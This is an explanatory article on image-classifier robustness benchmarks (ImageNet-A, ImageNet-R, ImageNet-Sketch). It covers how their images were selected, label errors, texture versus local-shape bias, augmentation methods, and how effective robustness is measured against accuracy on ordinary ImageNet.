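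The largest gains came from new architectures, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path to robustness. But the models they compared also differed in training and size. DeiT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and uses no convolutions, the sliding filters that the other networks in the table use. Its training also included heavy augmentation, including Mixup, which alone had added more than four points to ResNet-50. DeiT-small, which is about as large as Res2Net-50, leads it by less than five points.

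### What the networks mistake for what

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of failure. Networks apply visual concepts too broadly, labelling metal objects as sundials, thin lines that radiate from a point as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), bicycles and even circles as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. They also rely heavily on colour and texture. A network confidently labelled one picture a banana, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed its colours.

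Other mistakes occur because networks associate objects with things that often appear next to them, such as nails with wood, shovels with snow, garbage trucks with dumpsters, and capuchin monkeys with leafy branches. Some predictions also change between nearly identical frames. An American alligator swimming through a series of frames was classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These are impressions, with no count of how many photographs belong to each kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) made a small count in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They took 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A and made heatmaps of the areas that most influenced a ResNeXt-50 network's answer. The network was right on six. In about 70% of the others, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. For example, the network labelled a stingray a "volcano" with 88% confidence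 because of what surrounded it. They judged the overlap by eye, which is a rough method, but 70% is a large share.

### Selection by machine

The filter removed every photograph that its ResNet-50s classified correctly, so those networks score about zero on ImageNet-A. This leaves a bend near ResNet-50 in plots of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy. Any classifier that makes mistakes would score zero on a collection of them, so the ResNet-50 scores are uninformative. The informative result is that other networks also fail on these photographs.

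Call the filtering classifier A and another classifier B. B's accuracy on the photographs that A gets wrong is

1 − P(A and B both wrong) / P(A wrong).

Suppose classifiers A and B are each wrong on 8% of 10,000 ordinary photographs, and B is then tested on the 800 that A got wrong. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B is wrong on 8% of those 800, or 64 photographs, and scores 92%. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it scores 0%, even though it is equally good on ordinary photographs in both cases. A score on a filtered set therefore depends mainly on how much the two classifiers' mistakes overlap. DenseNet-121 scored 2%, so it failed on nearly everything that both ResNet-50s failed on.

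The filter was also stricter than the example, since it kept a photograph only if both networks failed on every crop. A stricter filter lowers every classifier's score. If one photograph in ten has a 62% chance of being misclassified by any given classifier, and the others have a 2% chance, each classifier is again wrong on 8% overall. A second classifier would score about 52% on the first one's mistakes, and a third would score about 39% on photographs that the first two got wrong, although no classifier is any worse. The 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore overstates how similar the networks' mistakes are in general. It is still far below either score in this example, so there must be many photographs on which practically every convolutional network of the time failed.

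Basart says that filtered photographs "transfer" to an unseen model if it does about as badly on them as the model used to filter them. By this definition they transfer very well to DenseNet-121 and only partly to DeiT-base, which gets more than a quarter of them right. A network can score higher on ImageNet-A by being better at recognising difficult objects or by making different mistakes from ResNet-50. DeiT's design is very unlike ResNet-50's, so some of its lead may come from making different mistakes.

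Classifiers also share many mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the 50,000 validation images, and all 66 were wrong on 1,892 of them. If their mistakes were independent, there would be almost no such images. But 61% of these images had wrong labels, so correct answers were counted as mistakes, and many of the rest showed several objects. Only 204 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which suggests that shared failures of the kind ImageNet-A collects exist in ordinary test sets but are rare.

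### Selection by people

The graduate students made a second selection, keeping a photograph only if they could see clearly what it showed. ImageNet-A therefore contains only photographs that networks got wrong and people could recognise, which is largely why people do far better on it (about 90%, by the makers' own estimate). People would do badly on a set of terrier photographs chosen because a network names them correctly and most people do not. That set would be an equally poor measure of whether people or networks are better at recognising things.

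The drop of about 90 points also doesn't estimate how often a classifier would fail in use. That depends on how common such photographs are, which can't be learned from a set chosen for its failures. Guo estimated it by applying a version of the filter, with one ResNet-50 instead of two, to the 10,000 ordinary validation images of the same 200 classes. Only 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had wrong labels, which leaves about 1.7%. Accuracy on photographs of this sort rises from 2% with DenseNet-121 to 28% with DeiT-base, but that gain alone would add less than half a point to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

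The proportion depends on where the photographs come from. Among the iNaturalist dragonflies, 11% remained after a filter that used two networks. Some of those photographs were surely unclear or mislabelled, and dragonflies are small and thin, but ResNet-50 does seem to fail more often on photographs people take of insects in the wild than on ImageNet's.

Basart compares ImageNet-A to the work of an "adversarial photographer", a hypothetical attacker who can photograph an object from any viewpoint but does not alter the picture. Because networks share mistakes, such an attacker could find photographs that fool a freely available ResNet-50 and expect many of them to fool a different system, without having access to it. Accuracy on photographs like these is therefore more relevant than average accuracy for a content filter that people are trying to evade.

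### Backgrounds and small objects

Hendrycks and colleagues had mentioned misleading backgrounds as one of several kinds of failure. Li and colleagues thought these backgrounds were a main cause of the failures. They compared photographs from ImageNet-A and ImageNet and noticed that the foxes in ImageNet-A were often very small and that more clutter surrounded the objects. Some of the stingrays in ImageNet-A were lying on a shore or in the air, while those in ImageNet are mostly in water.

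They first tested this with Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects, and took the class of its most confident detection as its answer. Compared with plain classifiers given equally large images, the detector raised accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2% with ResNet-50 as the underlying network, and from 7.4% to 22.3% with the larger ResNeXt-101. EfficientNet-B7, a much stronger classifier, went from 38.1% to 45.7% when it classified proposed regions instead of the whole photograph. A version of it trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, reached 53.95%, which they believed to be the best result so far for a model trained only on ImageNet.

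Ten volunteers then cut the objects out by hand, as Borji had done for ObjectNet.

| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Cropping helps, since ResNeXt-50 gained just as much as ResNet-50 and was not used to select the photographs. ResNet-50's gain alone would be weak evidence, because the makers chose photographs that it got wrong in their original form, and almost any change to them might produce some right answers.

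Borji's crops both removed the background and enlarged the object, so Li and colleagues tried to measure how much each change contributed to the gain. They sorted the cropped images by size and ran ResNet-50 on each group at a resolution that kept the object about as large as in the whole photograph. Accuracy was 16.9%, so about 17 of the 25 points gained came from removing the background and about 8 from enlarging the object. The split is approximate because the images were much smaller than those ResNet-50 was trained on, down to a sixteenth of the usual width.

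Taesiri and colleagues found that just enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and cropping to the centre also raised ResNet-50's accuracy, from 0.09% to 14.58%. This worked partly because most of the objects are near the centre, and partly because the filter's ten crops varied the position of the frame but did not zoom in. A photograph with a small object could therefore be kept even if the network would have recognised the object from closer up. When Guo reran the filter on ordinary images, the object filled a median of 21% of the picture in the correctly labelled images it kept, against 44% in all images of those classes. When Guo used a filter that tried 324 crops at many scales, it kept almost no photographs with small objects. The small objects in ImageNet-A are therefore partly a result of how the filter cropped the photographs.

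The size and position of the object do not explain every failure. Taesiri and colleagues ran the same lenient test on ImageNet-A as on ObjectNet, counting a photograph as correctly classified if the classifier was right on any one of many crops. ResNet-50 still failed on 44% of ImageNet-A's photographs with its 36 most useful crops, although random guesses would succeed on 18% under the same rule. With all 324 crops, it failed on a third.

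To study the difficulty that remains without the effects of background and object size, Li and colleagues made a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They removed photographs with extremely small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, then cropped the rest so that the object filled about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6% on the 3,286 remaining images. Two people, who had first studied 600 training images and passed a test on ordinary photographs, scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Both people were wrong on 47 of those images, and the images that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the networks. The networks still made familiar mistakes, such as calling a chameleon a lynx. So backgrounds account for a good part of ImageNet-A's difficulty, as Li and colleagues argued, but networks also have trouble with the objects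 themselves.

### Wrong labels

Selecting photographs that a classifier got wrong also selects mislabelled ones, because a correct answer to a mislabelled photograph counts as a mistake. The students' checks were supposed to catch these, but some got through. One "ambulance" photograph contains no ambulance, and one labelled "cucumber" shows eyeshades. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs, 1.7% of the set, that showed several classes of object or in which the volunteers could not recognise the object even when they knew the label.

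Volkov and colleagues put the number higher, at 433 or more wrong labels (5.8% of the set), using the method that gave them 436 in ObjectNet. Where their two models agreed, the shared answer differed from the official label in 14.8% of 3,541 cases, while on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes it was wrong in only 2.6%. The method assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is particularly doubtful here because ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen for misleading a classifier.

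Guo avoided this assumption by asking a volunteer to check 200 of the photographs without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 the volunteer could decide on, 10% had wrong labels (margin of error 5% to 16%), compared with 6.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of these classes, so there is no clear sign that ImageNet-A is worse. In Guo's replay, 24% of the photographs selected by the filter alone had wrong labels, so the students seem to have removed most of the mislabeled ones.

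For the other 60 photographs, the volunteer saw the label and a definition of the class but still could not tell whether the label was right. This casts doubt on the idea that the photographs are clear to people. One person's judgement is weak evidence, though the same volunteer was undecided on only one of 30 control images, which were probably easier. Even if all 60 labels were wrong, bringing the total to 37%, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the remaining photographs would score about 57%, so label errors cannot account for a score of 2%.

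Wrong labels would be a greater problem for anyone who repeated the procedure with a better classifier. When Guo ran the filter on ordinary images with AlexNet in place of ResNet-50, 861 photographs remained, and 14% of them were mislabelled. With BEiTv2, one of the strongest networks in the comparison, only 58 remained, and 57% were mislabelled.

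## ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: drawings, toys and other renditions

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A contain photographs of real things, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain renditions, which are depictions other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, plush toys and line drawings. A pencil sketch of a leopard has roughly the right outline, but it has no colour, little fur texture and often a blank background. A classifier that relies on colour, texture or background will have trouble recognising it.

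### Sketches from Google Images

Several collections of sketches already existed in 2019, but the largest that Wang and colleagues mention, *Quick, Draw!*, had only 345 classes. They wanted one that matched ImageNet's validation set, with 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. For every class they typed "sketch of" and the class name into Google Images, limited the search to black-and-white pictures, and took 100 results. They then deleted by hand any pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies. The released set is slightly larger than planned, with 50,889 images according to TensorFlow's catalogue page, *imagenet sketch*.

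The copies make the set less informative than its size suggests. A class with 30 sketches and 20 copies still has only 30 different drawings, and a rotated copy tests a classifier on an unusual pose as well as on a drawing. The cleaning also missed some faults. ImageNet-R reuses these sketches but omits some pitch-black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly.

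Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also hard to tell apart in drawings. A quick sketch of a Norwich terrier could pass for a Norfolk terrier, and the test images for "red wine" are all black and white, so they don't show the wine's color. A classifier that answers "goblet" for a drawing of a full wine glass has made a reasonable guess, but the answer counts as wrong because the official label is "red wine". Classifiers therefore lose some accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch because the drawings lack information needed to identify the class.

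### Renditions from Flickr

ImageNet-R avoids most of this difficulty by using 200 classes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues, several of whom had also made ImageNet-A, explain that they preferred classes that people often depict. Renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than those of radiators. Some classes, such as "triceratops", were unsuitable because ImageNet already has many renditions of them.

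The ImageNet-R team searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the correct results, such as the pictures that showed a lighthouse among those found with "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students checked the selection again and removed images with wrong labels or with objects from more than one class. The finished set has 30,000 images, an average of 150 per class.

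ImageNet-R also includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, without the mirrored copies. There are about 50 of these drawings per class, so they make up at most about a third of ImageNet-R. Because the two test sets overlap, a classifier that improves on one will automatically improve somewhat on the other.

ImageNet-R is in one respect a harsher test than ObjectNet, because ImageNet had a rule against paintings and drawings. Photos of overturned chairs, like those in ObjectNet, are rare in ImageNet, but it should contain no embroidered pictures of chairs.

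### Losses of 52 and 56 points

ResNet-50 has an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of the 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, a difference of 56 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues used AlexNet as the baseline for ImageNet-Sketch, where it scored 12.0% top-1 and 24.8% top-5. But AlexNet dates from 2012, three years before the first claims of superhuman accuracy, so its low scores are weak evidence about them. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, gives scores for more suitable networks. The top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50, from 2015, falls 52 points, from 76.1% on ImageNet to 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

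ResNet-50 is a smaller relative of the system that won the 2015 competition, and its top-5 error of about 7% is a little worse than the human annotator's 5.1%. Swin-T, a later vision transformer of about the same size, is a fairer example. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is 81.2%, compared with 78.4% for the best single network that Kaiming He and colleagues had in early 2015. On ImageNet-Sketch it scores 29.1%, the same 52-point drop as ResNet-50.

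ResNet-50 loses a similar number of percentage points on the two test sets, but it keeps 39% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R and only 32% on ImageNet-Sketch. This does not prove that sketches are harder for it than toys and paintings, because ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000 classes to choose from and ImageNet-R has only 200. Choosing among more classes is harder, and a classifier that is less sure of its answer loses more accuracy when the picture changes in any way. The ImageNet-R scores are averages over all kinds of rendition, so they do not show whether origami is harder than graffiti.

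### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known explanation for such failures is texture bias, the tendency to classify objects mostly by surface pattern and much less by overall shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), before either test set existed, that convolutional networks (CNNs) have this bias. Many researchers at the time assumed that these networks combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

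Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They had chosen pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. In greyscale, people and networks still recognised almost all of the objects. When the researchers turned the objects into black silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and when they reduced the pictures to edges, the gap was even larger.

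Geirhos and colleagues pointed out an obvious weakness in their first result. The networks had not been trained on silhouettes or edge drawings, and networks tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They might have failed for that reason, whatever cues they relied on.

The researchers therefore used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture suggested different categories. One picture had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes others, including a bear made up of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces. Ten people saw 1,280 of these pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then they clicked on one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was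 no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture.

The result is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

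ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. There were a lot of these because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

Texture bias is a case of shortcut learning, since a network can often classify ImageNet images correctly from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNet, a type of network that processes small patches of an image separately and so cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reaches a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

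To take this shortcut away, they built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every image has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Two pictures of lemurs may have the brushwork of different paintings, so texture no longer predicts the label. The BagNet with 9-by-9 patches reached 10.0% accuracy on this version. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape in 81% of the conflict pictures, up from 22% when trained on ordinary ImageNet. The same architecture can learn to use shape, so the bias toward texture comes largely from the training images.

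Training on stylised images alone lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised and ordinary images gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary images raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's accuracy.

### Training on distorted images

If networks fail on renditions because of texture bias, making texture less reliable in training should help. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-R, along with several methods that don't specifically target texture.

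| Network | Change | Error on ordinary images | Error on ImageNet-R | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Self-attention layers | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
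| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | More layers | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Larger, newer design | 6.2% | 57.5% | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% | 41.8 |

The adversarially trained network has the smallest drop of any ResNet-50 in the table, but also the highest error on ImageNet-R. Its drop is small only because it does so badly on ordinary images. A smaller drop is an improvement only if the error on the new test set also falls.

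Three data augmentation methods each lowered the error by 5 to 6 points. Two of them, AugMix and the style transfer used to make Stylized-ImageNet, already existed. The third, DeepAugment, was new. It sends each training image through a neural network that outputs another image, such as one built for compressing or sharpening pictures. As the image passes through, DeepAugment randomly alters the network, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The image comes out with odd colours, smears or patterns, but usually still shows a recognisable object. The classifier then trains on both the distorted and the original images.

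The choice of image-producing network hardly matters. In a variant called Noise2Net, Hendrycks and colleagues used small, untrained networks with random weights. The error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, about the same as with the two trained networks (57.8%), so the benefit seems to come from the variety of the distortions. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 10.7 points, nearly the sum of their separate reductions of 6.1 and 5.0, so the two methods seem to correct mostly different errors.

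These gains conflict with the view, associated with Taori and colleagues, that such methods do little for natural distribution shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues also took the gains as evidence of texture bias, since methods that distort texture helped on images with unfamiliar textures. Their other tests fit this reading, because the augmentations helped little on images that are probably difficult for reasons other than texture. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A by less than two points. None of the augmentations helped much with photographs of French shopfronts, on which a ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors as on North American ones.

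But the gains are smaller than the theory suggests they should be. The style-transfer network's ImageNet accuracy matches that of the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both ordinary and stylised images. Half of its training images had textures that were useless for predicting the label, yet its error on ImageNet-R was only 5.4 points lower than that of the standard network, whose accuracy had dropped by 56 points. DeepAugment, which was not designed to remove texture, did slightly better. Even the best combination of methods for ResNet-50 recovered only about a fifth of the drop. Either these methods leave much of the texture bias in place, or most of the drop has other causes.

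### More photographs and larger networks

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points, whereas the same change raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by about nine points. A likely reason is that ImageNet-21K also consists largely of photographs, so it adds more of the odd photographs found in ImageNet-A but not many more drawings. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images helped far more, though Instagram contains a lot of artwork.

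Larger networks did better even without training on drawings. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as ResNet-50, and its error was 5.2 points lower. Among ResNeXt networks, increasing the parameters from 25 million to 88 million lowered the error by 4.8 points. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that greater size reduces texture bias, but they did not measure the bias of these networks. Larger networks might simply be better at recognising objects in general.

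The extra photographs in ImageNet-21K hardly helped ResNet-50, but later results suggest that they may help a large modern network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports that ConvNeXt-XL, a very large network trained with the extra data of ImageNet-22K (another name for roughly the same collection), was right on 68.2% of ImageNet-R and 55.0% of ImageNet-Sketch, 32 and 31 points better than ResNet-50. These scores cannot settle whether the extra data helped, because ConvNeXt-XL also differs from ResNet-50 in size and design. Design and training can matter even without extra data. RVT-S, a small vision transformer built for robustness, has fewer parameters than ResNet-50 and trained only on the usual 1.2 million images, yet it scored 47.7% on ImageNet-R and 34.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

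### Penalising local patches

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test their own method, patch-wise adversarial regularization. It discourages the network from using cues that fit inside a small patch of the image, such as a bit of fur or a spot of colour, without altering the training images.

The method adds a second, very small classifier to one of the network's early layers. This patch classifier looks at one location at a time and tries to predict the label of the whole image from that location alone. If it succeeds, the early layer is passing on local cues that give the label away. Training therefore has two opposing parts. The patch classifier learns to make its own loss, L_patch, as small as possible, while the main network minimises

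L = L_final − λ × L_patch.

Here L_final measures how wrong the network's final answer is, L_patch is the patch classifier's loss averaged over all locations, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Because of the minus sign, the main network's loss falls when the patch classifier's loss rises. The main network must still get the final answer right, so it has to rely more on cues that only appear when several locations are combined.

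Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet for five more passes through the same photographs with this penalty. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%, compared with 12.92% for an earlier method, HEX. Adding extra data augmentation to the penalty raised accuracy to 14.94%, a larger gain than the penalty alone had produced.

The method did much better on PACS, a smaller collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. When AlexNet trained on the first three kinds of image, adding the penalty raised its accuracy on the sketches from 54% to 62.6%. The training images in PACS already included some kinds of rendition, and seven classes are much easier to tell apart than 1,000.

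The penalised version of AlexNet made a net gain of one point on ImageNet-Sketch by getting 1,617 sketches right that the original got wrong, and 1,098 wrong that the original got right. Both versions were right on another 5,025. The net gain is too large to be explained by which sketches happened to be in the test set. Some of the changed answers may come from the five extra passes, since any further training changes a network's answers to some extent.

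Some of the original AlexNet's mistakes fit the idea of texture bias, such as labelling an Afghan hound a mop, presumably because of the fur. It also labelled a stethoscope a hook and a tricycle a safety pin, which Wang and colleagues suspect was because of the stethoscope's curved tube and part of the tricycle's frame. Those are small shapes rather than textures, so these mistakes don't fit the idea. The penalised network also had trouble with details, and mistook three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, for crossword puzzles.

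### Texture or local shape

The hook and the safety pin fit a more recent criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, accept that networks and people use different cues but argue that Geirhos and colleagues misidentified the difference. They found three faults in the experiment with conflicting cues. The supposed textures also contained colours and small shapes. The textures covered the background as well as the object, so they filled more of the picture than the shape did. And people had answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

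The first fault seems the most serious. An aeroplane filled with clock faces contains many complete ones, so a network that labels the image "clock" may have recognised them by their shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 images from 16 categories, and 20 people saw each image for a fifth of a second. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Using a 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller shapes.

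| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall shape disrupted | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

CLIP, in the last column, is a vision transformer that learned from images paired with text. Shuffling the small pieces hurt ResNet-50's performance far more than any other change, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this reliance with the same architecture.

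The comparison between rows is not entirely fair, because the changes differ in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 would surely have lost more than 20% of its accuracy if the filter had removed nearly all texture. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. Comparing people and networks within a row is safer, since both saw the same pictures. Every change, including the loss of texture, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than people's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ResNet-50 relies heavily on local shape, but weaker evidence that it does not rely heavily on texture.

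It also gives a rough idea of what texture and colour alone could explain. If the effects of reducing texture and removing colour multiplied, ResNet-50 would keep 0.80 × 0.92, or about 73%, of its accuracy. On ImageNet-Sketch it keeps 32%. Some of the difference is due to the half-strength filter and to the easier task, which had only 16 categories and used images that ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. But drawings also differ from photos in ways that neither filter reproduces. Artists exaggerate proportions, leave out parts and replace shaded surfaces with lines, so the local shapes are different too. They also often leave out the background, whereas ImageNet-trained classifiers learned from images that had one.

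Networks that rely more on shape do not reliably generalise better. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared many networks and found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell steadily as shape bias rose, and that shape bias did not explain performance on new kinds of images in general. Shape bias may help with images that lack ImageNet's textures, such as renditions, but even there the best results came from adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of about 0.5, which used shape and texture about equally.

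AlexNet chose shape almost twice as often as ResNet-50 in the pictures with conflicting cues, yet it recognises only half as many of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. AlexNet is a weaker classifier overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape bias, but a preference for shape evidently does not make up for having learned the shapes less well.

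## Comparing accuracy drops between models and test sets

AlexNet loses fewer points than ResNet-50 on sketches only because its ImageNet accuracy is lower. It loses 44.5 points from an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%, while ResNet-50 loses 52, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust to sketches.

Comparing the sketch scores directly can also mislead, because a network that recognises objects better in general will usually recognise more of them in sketches too. Its higher score may be unrelated to how well it handles the change from photographs to drawings.

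### 204 models on the same tests

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to separate robustness from general accuracy. Most of the conditions were computer-made distortions at several strengths. They classed 78 of the models as standard because these were trained only on ImageNet's usual 1.2 million photographs, without any special method for robustness. Most of the others used such a method, and 30 were trained on much more data, in some cases a billion Instagram images.

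The natural shifts included ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and single frames from two video collections. In a stricter version of the video tests, a model also had to classify up to 20 nearly identical neighbouring frames correctly. An appendix adds ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

Taori and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on ordinary images on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted set on the vertical axis. They rescaled both accuracies with the logit function,

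logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% moves a model by 0.4 on this scale, and going from 89% to 99%, which removes ten of every eleven errors, moves it by 2.5.

After rescaling, the standard models lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on one of the two sets of video frames, and 83% on the other set. One can therefore predict a standard network's ObjectNet score quite well from its ImageNet accuracy, without knowing anything about its design.

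### Effective and relative robustness

The fitted line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from a standard model with accuracy x on ordinary images:

logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b.

The slope a and the intercept b come from the standard models only. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual accuracy on the shifted set and this baseline:

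ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

Relative robustness measures what an intervention, such as a new training method, does to a particular model. If f′ is the model f with the intervention, then

τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f).

On ImageNet-Sketch, for example, a line through the logit-transformed accuracies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 has a slope of about 0.94 and an intercept of about −2.23. Two networks are enough to show the arithmetic, but a proper fit needs many more. For the transformer Swin-T, which has 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 29.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its actual score is 29.1%, so its effective robustness is −0.6 points. Swin-T recognises far more sketches than AlexNet, but no more than expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

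The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For all three networks, the odds of being right on a sketch are about a tenth of the odds on an ImageNet photograph. If that factor stayed the same, a network with 90% accuracy on ImageNet would drop by about 43 points and one with 95% by about 30, even though both would be on the same line.

Suppose a new training method lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 60% on ImageNet and from 24.1% to 20% on sketches. The line predicts 13.5% on sketches for a network with 60% on ImageNet, so the retrained network has an effective robustness of +6.5 points. Its relative robustness is −4.1 points, so the original network would still be better for classifying sketches.

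Taori and colleagues found that, on the stricter test with one of the video collections, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5. A useful method needs positive values of both.

### Few models above the line

Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main ones above the line had trained on much more data, and on ImageNetV2 the advantage was small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. The most accurate model of all, an EfficientNet that had also used 300 million Google images, lost 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was slightly below the line. (CLIP and other later web-trained models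 rose much further above it.)

Taori and colleagues also trained networks on less data, using as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet's photographs or as few as 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the line relating the two. More pictures of the same kind therefore seem to improve general accuracy without adding effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Extra data may help only when it is more varied, or only in much larger amounts, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

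### The bend in ImageNet-A

A plot of accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images bends near ResNet-50's level. Networks below that level all score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above it, each additional percentage point on ordinary images comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

The bend comes from the filter, which kept only ResNet-50's mistakes. Weaker networks make nearly all the same mistakes, so the curve starts out flat. It then becomes steep because these mistakes make up the whole test set but only a small share of ordinary photographs. For example, if ResNet-50 is wrong on 8% of ordinary photographs, and a newer network corrects one in eight of these mistakes without making any new ones, the newer network scores one percentage point higher on ordinary photographs, but 12.5% instead of 0% on a test set made only of ResNet-50's mistakes.

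Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. A single line would have made most recent networks look unusually robust just because they were better than ResNet-50. Relative to the separate lines, methods for improving robustness made little difference.

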